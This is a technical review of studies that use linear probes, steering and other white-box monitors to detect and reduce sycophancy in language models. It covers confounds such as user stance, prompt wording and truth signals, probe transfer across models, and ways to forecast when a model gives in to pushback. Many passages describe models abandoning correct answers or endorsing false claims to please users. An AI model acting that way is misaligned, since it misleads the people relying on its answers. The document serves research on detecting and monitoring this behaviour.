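$$\log\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{third party}}}{1-P_{\text{third party}}}$$

Suppose a model's estimate is 50% with no opinion, 60% when Emma expects a deal and 70% when the user does. The total shift is 0.85, of which 0.41 comes from hearing Emma's opinion and 0.44 from the opinion being the user's. The real models differed greatly in how their shifts divided:

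| Model | Total shift | From a third party | Extra for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |

The total shift makes GPT-4o mini look much more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the user-specific part is almost the same for both. Llama 3.2 3B barely responded to third parties, so nearly all of its shift was specific to the user. The control may subtract too much, because quoting only one outside opinion can suggest that the user agrees with it. Atwell and colleagues expected this effect.

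Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested claims from a wider range of sources. Four recent commercial models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, which is some evidence that the models were not seeking the user's approval.

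Models that adopted fewer of the user's suggestions also tended to adopt fewer from credible sources. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

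A deference probe may therefore be detecting that the model is about to accept something in the prompt, whoever said it. Testing this requires examples in which the model adopts a claim from a textbook or a stranger. If the probe scores these as highly as examples of deference to the user, its signal isn't specific to the user. It might still predict sycophantic answers, but it would also flag cases where the model sensibly accepts a correction.

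### Wording in the prompt and the reply

Prompts meant to differ in only one way often differ in another as well. The SycEval benchmark compared objections raised before a model answers with objections raised afterwards, and attributed the difference in caving to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in SycEval's two mildest versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They wrote a late objection that also names one.

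Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When the message named an answer in both conditions, the timing effect reversed in three of five comparisons. A probe trained to distinguish SycEval's early and late objections could have learned to detect whether the message named an answer.

Using the same template for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. This increased caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and reduced it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same questions, although the instruction's wording also changed slightly.

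A probe that reads the end of the reply may only be recognising phrases such as "you're right". Giving the same prediction task to a classifier that sees only the text can test for this. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) did this for four reasoning models. Looking for the word "user" in their reasoning was only 50% to 56% accurate, close to chance, though the study does not rule out that sycophancy in one of the models, Falcon, is mostly a matter of wording. Reading the activations before the reply begins avoids the problem but limits what a probe can predict.

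### What a single prompt can reveal

At the last token of the prompt, a model's activations depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, because the model hasn't started sampling its answer. If a model answers the same prompt 100 times and defers in 30 of the runs, all 100 runs have the same activations at that token and receive the same probe score. The probe therefore can't predict which runs will defer. At best, it can estimate the model's 30% *propensity* to defer on that prompt.

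Because the same prompt can produce deference in one run and not in another, even a perfect probe has a limited AUROC. Suppose half of the prompts produce deference in 30% of runs and the other half in 70%. A probe that measured these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70 at predicting individual runs. If the rates were 10% and 90%, it could reach 0.90. A mediocre AUROC may therefore reflect the randomness of the replies, so it is better to compare the probe's output for each prompt with the share of that prompt's runs that end in deference. A single run in which the model always picks its most likely words is a poor substitute because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a model that defers in 20% of samples would appear never to defer.

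He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, faced the same limit in predicting behaviours such as deception. They sampled four answers to each prompt, but their baseline probe used only the prompt's activations, so it gave all four the same score. They also trained separate networks to forecast the answer's average activations. Probes applied to these forecasts predicted behaviour somewhat better than the baseline, but because the forecasts still came from the prompt, these probes too could only indicate what the model was likely to do.

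The limit matters more for models that reason at length. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting the success of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as they raised its reasoning effort from low to high. In haliseker's experiment, activations from before the model flipped and from before it refused to flip on the same dilemma had a cosine similarity above 0.999. A probe for flips scored 0.571 at the end of the prompt and 0.702 at the end of the reasoning, so the outcome was partly determined while the model reasoned.

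A prompt also determines the user's stance, so running it many times can't separate stance from deference at its last token. One alternative is to use many prompts that express the same stance but differ in how likely the model is to defer. This is the easiest approach, but it is open to every confound described above.

If a researcher gives identical prompts to two versions of a model, one fine-tuned to be more sycophantic, differences in the text can't explain a difference in probe scores. But fine-tuning may also change how the model represents the user's opinion, which could explain the difference instead.

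Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, keeping the prompt and original weights fixed. Jayabahu steered the lying version of Gemma-2-9B along the truth direction that had scored 1.000 on it, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In another version, which lied because of an instruction, the direction fitted only on ally trials changed the answers much more than the direction that decoded the truth better. A direction for deference could also decode well but have little effect on the answers.

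### Ranking prompts, ranking models and transferring a probe

A probe can correctly rank models by how often they defer, yet fail to identify which replies are deferential. This happens if we apply the stance-heavy probe from the made-up example to one model that never defers and another that always does, with half of the users favouring A and half favouring B. The average score is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the probe ranks them correctly. But with the threshold at 0.5, it flags exactly half of each model's replies, the ones to users who favour B.

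Ranking prompts within a model tests whether the model is more likely to defer on prompts with higher probe scores. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels shows how well it could do by chance. Separating two groups of prompts is an easier task, and success at it can be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reliably distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use, but its scores only weakly predicted how the judged behaviour varied from prompt to prompt.

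The outcome doesn't have to be a yes-or-no label. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much support a reply gives a claim, even if it never quite endorses or rejects it. They wrote prompts expressing different attitudes to each of 349 claims and removed any that supplied new evidence. Language-model judges then estimated the confidence v expressed in each prompt and the confidence c expressed in the reply, both as probabilities. For each claim p, the researchers fitted a line:

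$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha_p + \beta_p\,\text{logit}(v) + \varepsilon$$

The logit is the log-odds, α allows for how plausible the claim is to begin with, and ε is the remaining error. The slope β measures how far the reply moves with the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user does.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. With that slope, if the user's confidence in a claim rose from 12% to 88%, the confidence in the reply might rise from 12% to 30%. A measure that recorded only whether the model endorsed the claim would show no change. The slope for each claim would therefore be a more sensitive target for testing probes than a count of flipped answers.

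*Ranking models* tests whether models with higher average scores defer more. Each model counts as one data point, however many prompts it answers, so a study of ten models has a small sample. The correct ranking also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang ranked models by how far their answers moved when the user stated the opposite opinion, and again when the user only disputed the answer. The average rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.01.

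Botas and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation but 19 when the user assigned a task that assumed a dubious claim was true. A probe can't match a model's general level of sycophancy if different tests give different levels. Raw scores from probes fitted separately to each model also can't be compared directly, because they have no common scale.

*Transferring a frozen probe* means fitting it on one model and applying it to another without changing its weights or threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews evidence that probes fitted on a base model often work on its instruction-tuned version. Directions for detecting a planted behaviour also carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring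 Across Language Models* (2026) transfers probes across different models by first converting activations into a shared set of coordinates. A transferred probe predicted whether another model's maths solutions would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.78, against about 0.82 for a probe fitted on that model.

A probe may need a new threshold even when its ranking of examples transfers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a frozen probe for harmful prompts to models whose safety training had been damaged by further fine-tuning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, though a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813. With the old threshold, the average of the probe's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless prompts was only 60.2%. Setting a new threshold using harmless prompts raised this to 71.3%.

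AUROC can't be calculated for a clean model that never defers, because there are no positive examples to rank. The relevant measure is the frozen probe's false positive rate.

Fitting a new probe on each model can also create differences that have little to do with the models. Jayabahu gave the same Llama-3.1-8B model different system prompts and fitted a new truth probe on the ally trials for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. But frozen probes can also do worse than refitted ones. When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before concluding that a model's representations have changed.

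## Separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement

A model can repeat a user's answer either when it agrees with a user who is right or when it gives in to a user who is wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the activations differ between these two cases in all five assistant models they examined. But the difference may depend more on whether the reply is true than on why the model gave it.

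### The agreement grid

The experiments sort exchanges by the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*. For 18 − 12, the four possibilities are:

| | True reply (y = y*) | False reply (y ≠ y*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees (y = c)** | Genuine agreement: the user says 6, the model says 6 | Sycophantic agreement: the user says 5, the model says 5 |
| **Disagrees (y ≠ c)** | Correct disagreement: the user says 5, the model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the user says 6, the model says 5 |

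The exchanges come from nine datasets. One contains arithmetic, and the others contain simple statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The user is right about half the time.

The knowledge filter tests the model on each question with no opinion in the prompt. It keeps a question only if the model assigns the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other answer and gives the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 samples.

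Vennemeyer and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of agreement against all the other examples. For sycophantic agreement, the other examples were genuine agreement and both kinds of disagreement. They computed a third direction for excessive praise, such as calling a maths professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

The probes read activations at the end of the reply, and their performance depended heavily on the exact position. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.97 at the last token but 0.68 two tokens earlier. On general factual claims, it was 1.00 at the last token and 0.56 two tokens earlier. Because these activations come from a finished reply, they can't show whether the model was already going to defer before it answered.

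The model also probably didn't defer in most of the examples. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a false claim. Yet a test on Llama-3.3-70B used 10,000 examples of sycophantic agreement, the same number as for genuine agreement. Most of the sycophantic replies must have come from the dataset and been given to the model as text, rather than generated by it. If so, the user's claim didn't cause those replies, and they aren't deference in the counterfactual sense.

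### One direction becomes two

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was 0.07. From layer 30 onward they partly converged again. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of agreement apart rose as the directions diverged, from between 0.6 and 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 to above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

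The early layers contained a signal for agreement in general. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the classification was right for 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements, but it mistook 4,213 of the 10,000 sycophantic agreements for genuine ones. In the late layers, it mistook 749. The early signal could be as simple as a match between the user's number and the model's, just as matching words might explain the Alice experiment.

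Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three of the models with these directions, one layer at a time, and averaged the changes over all layers. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the largest change in any behaviour they were not targeting:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement, when targeted | Largest side effect | Genuine agreement, when targeted | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
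| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

This is impressively selective. But sycophantic agreement started near zero and genuine agreement started at its maximum, so the researchers could only raise the first and lower the second. Fixing a sycophantic model requires lowering sycophantic agreement without losing genuine agreement, and these questions couldn't test that because the model showed almost no sycophancy on them to begin with.

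In another test, the directions for one behaviour were collected from all nine datasets and removed from the activations. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement cut the AUROC for detecting it to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is about chance. Removing the directions for genuine agreement left sycophantic agreement detectable in later layers. In early layers, it made sycophantic agreement somewhat harder to detect, as you would expect if the two behaviours shared a signal there.

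Steering had a weaker effect on harder questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They didn't apply the knowledge filter. Without steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering against the sycophantic direction at eight times the strength used on the simple questions lowered this only to 45.3%.

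Genuine agreement fell only from 6.2% to 6.0%, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall. In relative terms, steering removed about 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement, and that 3% is only about five replies.

In SYCON-Bench, a simulated user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. On this benchmark, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation, respectively.

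### Could the probe be detecting truth?

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the reply is true, and models represent truth well. Signals for truth and agreement together might therefore produce all of these results without any signal for deference.

Consider a toy model whose activations contain only two numbers. The first is 1 if the reply matches the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the reply is true and 0 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement is (1, 1), correct disagreement is (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement is (0, 0). With equal numbers of each, the two difference-in-means directions are

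$$\text{sycophantic: } (1,0) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

$$\text{genuine: } (1,1) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

These directions are perpendicular (cosine similarity 0). The sycophantic direction scores sycophantic agreement at 2/3, genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement at 0, and correct disagreement at −2/3. Its AUROC is therefore 1.0, although nothing in the activations indicates whether the user influenced the reply.

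The toy model can also reproduce the pattern across layers. Suppose true replies have a second number of k instead of 1, so that k measures how strong the truth signal is compared with the agreement signal. The cosine similarity between the two directions is then

$$\frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}$$

With no truth signal, k is 0 and the similarity is 1. When k reaches about 0.93, the similarity is 0.07, the value in Qwen3-30B at layer 25. Plausibly, early layers register only whether two numbers match and later layers compute which number is correct. The partial return after layer 30 would mean that one signal had become stronger relative to the other.

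As expected, removing the sycophantic direction when k is 1 leaves the genuine one intact, because the two are perpendicular. When k is 0, they are the same direction, so removing either removes both.

Separate effects on agreement and truth also explain why the steering is selective. Adding the sycophantic direction pushes the model toward agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right, so genuine agreement doesn't change. Subtracting the genuine direction pushes the model toward disagreement and falsehood, which moves it away from the correct answer when the user is right but has no net effect on the choice between the two answers when the user is wrong.

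The paper's controls rule out a probe that detects only falsehood or only agreement, but not one that combines the two. The most relevant control is incorrect disagreement, where the replies are false but don't agree with the user. A probe for falsehood alone would score these replies the same as sycophantic agreement, so its AUROC could be no higher than about 0.83 if the four groups were the same size. A probe for agreement alone would have the same limit, because it would score sycophantic and genuine agreement the same. The observed values are well above 0.83.

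The knowledge filter doesn't help here. It makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but it also selects the questions on which the model can identify false replies, where the truth signal should be clearest. Comparing the results with random labels rules out chance, and varying the praise keeps the praise probe from relying on a few stock phrases, but neither addresses the truth signal.

The truth explanation is more plausible because eight of the nine datasets came from Marks and Tegmark's earlier research on how models represent true and false statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues also followed that research in using differences in means and reading the activations at the end of the statement.

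Probes can also easily detect whether a statement is true in models with no assistant training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* tested probes on pairs of statements that differed only in the answer, such as whether a man had served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. With a million labels, the AUROC for truth rose from 0.82 in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model to 0.94 in the largest.

There is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a single, universal truth signal explains the results on the agreement grid. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes for truth transferred well between most kinds of statement, including definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies. Assistant training moved the representation of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. If the truth signal were universal, the probes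 should have worked on sycophantic lies too. But a truth signal that changes with the social setting could still explain the grid results, and the lies in that study may differ from the short replies in the grid.

A direct test would fit a truth direction on plain statements with no user, remove it from the activations, and check whether sycophantic and genuine agreement remain separable. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for genuine agreement and praise but not one for truth, and they describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question. If the two kinds of agreement remained separable, the remaining signal would be a better candidate for deference. It would then also have to distinguish them in replies that the model chose itself.

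### Agreeing with both sides

Questions of taste avoid the problem because neither answer is false. Buchan's dual-stance test counts a topic as sycophantic if the model agrees with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven of 25 topics met this standard in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs or summer versus winter, and the seventh was a common belief about sugar. For comparison, Buchan used well-established facts, such as the fact that vaccines don't cause autism.

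Buchan steered the model at layer 8 with a vector equal to the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89% of its starting value. Agreement with the true statements started at 96% and fell by 14%. In a separate sweep of steering strengths, the same strength left agreement at 9% on the sycophantic topics and 72% on the true statements, so steering may reduce agreement with true statements by more than 14%.

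This is consistent with the selective steering on the agreement grid, because the two experiments used different directions. Buchan's direction contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, so steering with it should affect genuine agreement too. Layer 8 may also be too early to separate the two kinds, since the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in the early layers of the models tested on the agreement grid.

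The large difference in how steering affected the two kinds of agreement is more surprising. Buchan's matched baselines rule out the explanation that one agreement rate fell further because it started higher. But two agreement rates close to 100% can result from very different logit leads for the model's preferred answer. On a yes-or-no question, a 3-logit lead for "yes" produces that answer about 95% of the time, and a 10-logit lead produces it more than 99.99% of the time. These rates are hard to tell apart with 20 trials. If steering reduces each lead by 5 logits, the first rate falls to 12% and the second to 99.3%.

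So a single, general push toward disagreement could cause most of the difference if the model held its opinions about cats more weakly than its knowledge of vaccines. Buchan raises a similar possibility, that agreeing with both sides may measure how shallow the agreement is. Across the 25 topics, the lower of the model's agreement rates with the two sides had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering, and on 12 new topics the correlation was 0.84.

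Buchan compared the main directions of variation in the model's representations of sycophantic and genuine agreement. Their similarity was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the agreeing cases at random. The steering direction overlapped the sycophantic and genuine sets of directions about equally.

Subject matter could explain the low similarity, because Buchan read the activations before the reply began. The sycophantic prompts were mostly about pets, seasons and drinks, while the factual ones were about vaccines, the moon landing and the shape of the Earth. A random split mixes these subjects, so it should produce more similar groups whether or not the model represents deference. A fairer comparison would use only matters of taste. It would compare topics where the model agrees with every user to topics where it has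 a stable preference, such as books over movies.

The effect of the instructions may be the most useful result for separating stance from deference. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation. When Buchan stated the same opinions without this instruction, agreement on the sycophantic topics dropped from 93% to 5%. With an instruction to answer as an expert, it was 2%. The user's stance was the same in all three versions, so a stance probe should score them alike, while a deference probe should score the casual version much higher. The instructions would be a confound, so a good test would need several wordings of each.

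Steering did more harm under the neutral instructions, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% reduction under the casual instructions at the same steering strength.

Buchan suggests that sycophantic and genuine agreement might be easier to distinguish in individual attention heads, because the heads' signals are mixed in the residual stream. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating a few early heads that carry the user's stated opinion reduced sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on prompts without an opinion. This is encouraging, but agreement with users who are right has to be tested separately.

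### Accuracy when the user is right

One steering study, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), reports no such damage. It used *persona vectors*, which are directions for playing a role. The direction for a skeptic is the average activation while the model plays a skeptic minus the average while it behaves as usual. The study compared the directions for three roles, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, with a direction fitted on sycophantic and honest answers.

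Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B answered questions from a survey of philosophers, choosing between two answers in prompts where the user stated a view. On average, the three roles changed the model's preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the targeted direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen.

One test used eight true claims and eight false ones to check whether the steered Qwen model would dispute anything it was told. Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, whether it was unsteered or steered with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector or the targeted direction. An earlier keyword-based scoring method had given the targeted direction only 9 out of 16, against 13 for Skeptic and 14 for Judge. But it had marked some correct answers wrong, including one that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. The persona vectors' apparent advantage disappeared when an AI reviewer regraded the replies.

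Only the eight true claims test agreement with a user who is right, and eight successes are weak evidence that steering is safe. If steering spoiled 14% of such replies, the proportion Buchan found in Llama, there would be about a 30% chance of no failures in eight attempts. The grading was also more lenient than Buchan's, because a reply that disputed a true claim could still pass if it contained the correct fact.

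In Qwen, the targeted direction lowered the preference for the user's answer by 1.97 logits, but random directions of the same strength lowered it by 1.10 on average. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. In Gemma, random directions had much smaller effects.

The persona vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted direction, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Very different directions can therefore reduce sycophancy by similar amounts, and a direction that works for steering might make a poor probe.

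### Does one probe cover every kind of deference?

A probe fitted on arithmetic might fail to detect when a model gives in on politics. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this by fitting probes on one kind of sycophancy and applying them to another. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim and the user objects with a line such as "That's plain wrong." In the opinion conversations, the model first takes a neutral or opposing position, and the user objects in the same way. A reply counts as sycophantic if the model then accepts the user's claim or adopts the user's opinion.

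The table shows the AUROCs on each kind of conversation. The last row for each model comes from a classifier that uses only the words of the reply, fitted and tested on the same kind:

| Model | Fitted on | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | words only | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
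| | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| | both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | words only | 0.88 | 0.84 |

When a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy, opinion or factual, was tested on the other, its score fell by only 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma but by 0.22 or 0.30 in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds were also more alike in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19.

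In Gemma, the factual probe transferred well to opinions, with an AUROC of 0.91, which is evidence against the truth objection. Opinions have no correct answer, so a probe that detected only false answers should fail on them.

The probes may be detecting the wording of the reply. Baez and colleagues read the activations after the reply, and in Gemma a classifier that used only the words did almost as well as the probes. One of the factual replies begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and one of the opinion replies begins "You're right to push back." A probe that detected phrases like these would transfer easily between the two kinds of conversation. Llama's activations contained more information beyond the words, but its probes could still have transferred poorly because Llama words its two kinds of concession differently. Testing the word classifier on the kind of conversation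 it wasn't trained on would help settle this. If it also transferred well in Gemma and badly in Llama, the models might differ mainly in how they write.

The probes fitted on both factual and opinion deference detected both well, even in Llama, so a single probe can cover two kinds of deference whose directions are nearly perpendicular. If factual deference raises one number in the activations and opinion deference raises another, a probe that adds the two numbers will detect either. This gives little assurance about kinds of deference that aren't in the training data. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both directions for agreement, so a probe for sycophantic agreement would probably miss flattery.

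Steering benefits more from treating sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions separately. With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues could lower Llama's sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before its replies deteriorated too much. When they set the strength of each direction separately, they could lower it to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy by motive instead of topic and proposes three modes, which are agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. In Gemma-2-9B, linear probes distinguished these modes with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. An AI judge that saw only the replies chose correctly among the three modes and two comparison conditions 58% of the time.

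The system prompts could easily account for the perfect separation. Jain and colleagues created each mode with one fixed system prompt. For conflict avoidance, for instance, they told the model to play a "highly risk-averse, cautious, and conflict-sensitive person". They combined these prompts with 948 social situations and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied. They then subtracted the activations for the same situation with a neutral persona, which removes most of the situation's effect and leaves the effect of the system prompt.

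A probe therefore only had to recognise which of three system prompts was at the start of the input. The test used new situations but the same three prompts, so perfect accuracy would be unsurprising even if the model never agreed with anybody. The judge never saw the system prompts, which explains why it did so much worse.

Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out with 80 new scenarios that had no persona. Probes fitted on these still distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance for warmth, a chance of promotion or recognition for approval, and a hostile person making threats for conflict avoidance. A probe could distinguish the modes by the subject of the scenario, with no information about why the model might agree.

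Applying a probe trained on the persona prompts to the new scenarios is a better test because the texts are different. At layer 18, the probe's accuracy was 35%, against 33% for guessing. The researchers then standardised each set of activations with its own average and spread to remove the constant effect of having a persona prompt. Accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and reached 82% at layer 22, the best of the six layers they tried.

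The transfer may reflect shared themes, since the conflict-avoiding persona prompt and the hostile scenarios both concern backlash, and the approval-seeking prompt and the promotion scenarios both concern social rewards. Removing the directions for the modes also had little effect on the model's next word, less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. A stronger test would use many wordings of each persona prompt and hold some out for evaluation. It would also check that the model gave in to someone, and whether the probe could still identify the mode when all three kinds of persona faced a user with the same mistaken belief.

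## Predicting whether a model gives in to pushback

When a user objects to an answer without giving a reason, a model can keep its answer or give in. A probe uses the activations at the end of the objection to predict which the model will do. The published results appear to conflict. One research group reports a probe that distinguishes giving in from resisting with 99.6% accuracy in a 4-billion-parameter model, while another found that probes on models of about that size do only somewhat better than guessing.

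### A probe that may have read the reply

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B the TruthfulQA questions. They objected to each answer with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and let the model answer again. An exchange counted as sycophantic if the first answer was right and the second was wrong. They then fitted linear probes to the residual stream, the feed-forward blocks and every attention head. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream (layer 15) and at 97.3% in the feed-forward blocks (around layer 10).

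Neither the paper nor its appendices state which token the probes read, but a sample pair of examples strongly suggests that it is in the model's second reply. In both examples, the user asks whether the T. rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the model correctly says humans, and the user objects in the same words. The second reply then begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!" in one example and "I understand your doubt" in the other. The activations are identical up to the end of the objection, so no probe could tell the two examples apart before the second reply.

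If the training data consists of pairs like this, the probes must have had access to part of the reply and may be using its wording to detect that the model gave in. Near-perfect accuracy would then be unsurprising, because the words-only classifier that Baez and colleagues fitted to a larger Gemma model's replies did almost as well as their probes.

The attention patterns also fit this explanation. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. The second group spread its attention more evenly over the conversation.

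The sycophancy probes had little in common with truth probes. The average cosine similarity between their weights across heads was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 best heads. Steering toward truth made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't change how often it abandoned a correct one. These results are evidence that the sycophancy probes don't merely detect false replies. But a probe that detected apologies would also have little in common with a truth probe, so the results don't show that the sycophancy probes detect deference.

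Genadi and colleagues also steered the models against the probes' directions. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct first answer:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
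| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering the feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the paper fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 when its attention heads were steered, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama showed a large effect, dropping from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. Steering Llama's residual stream worked no better than steering its heads in a random direction.

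The steering also affected the model's answers, not just its politeness. With its heads steered, Gemma still apologised for its answer about the T. rex but then repeated the correct answer. A direction learned from replies can therefore help change replies even if it can't predict them.

### A protocol for testing forecasts

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, read only the last token of the prompt, after the user's objection. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in four separate conversations, where the user expressed plain doubt, claimed expertise, said the answer was upsetting, or said everyone else disagreed. None of the objections named another answer.

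A conversation counted as a *flip* if the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and a *hold* if it kept the correct answer. Conversations in which the model withdrew its answer without giving a new one were excluded. A language model graded the replies, because searching them for the correct answer missed many flips. For example, if the correct answer is Mars, the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" is a flip but still contains "Mars".

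To avoid finding a direction that merely identifies flip-prone questions, Aamir and Bin Adil compared flips and holds on the same question. If Q is the set of questions that produced at least one of each, their direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{x}_q^{\,\text{flip}} - \bar{x}_q^{\,\text{hold}}\right)$$

where each x̄ is an average activation. The topic and the model's first answer are the same in all four conversations about a question, so their effects should largely cancel. So should the effect of the model's confidence in its first answer.

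The four conversations about each question share most of their text, so a probe fitted on three of them has an unfair advantage on the fourth. To avoid this, the researchers left out one question at a time, fitted the probe on all the others, and scored the conversations about the omitted question. They then pooled the scores from all the questions and calculated one AUROC.

They then repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the flip and hold labels shuffled within each question, to see how well it would do with meaningless labels. A direction passed only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded the average of the shuffled runs by two standard deviations. They set these criteria in advance. To check the pipeline, they used it to distinguish prompts with pushback from prompts without it.

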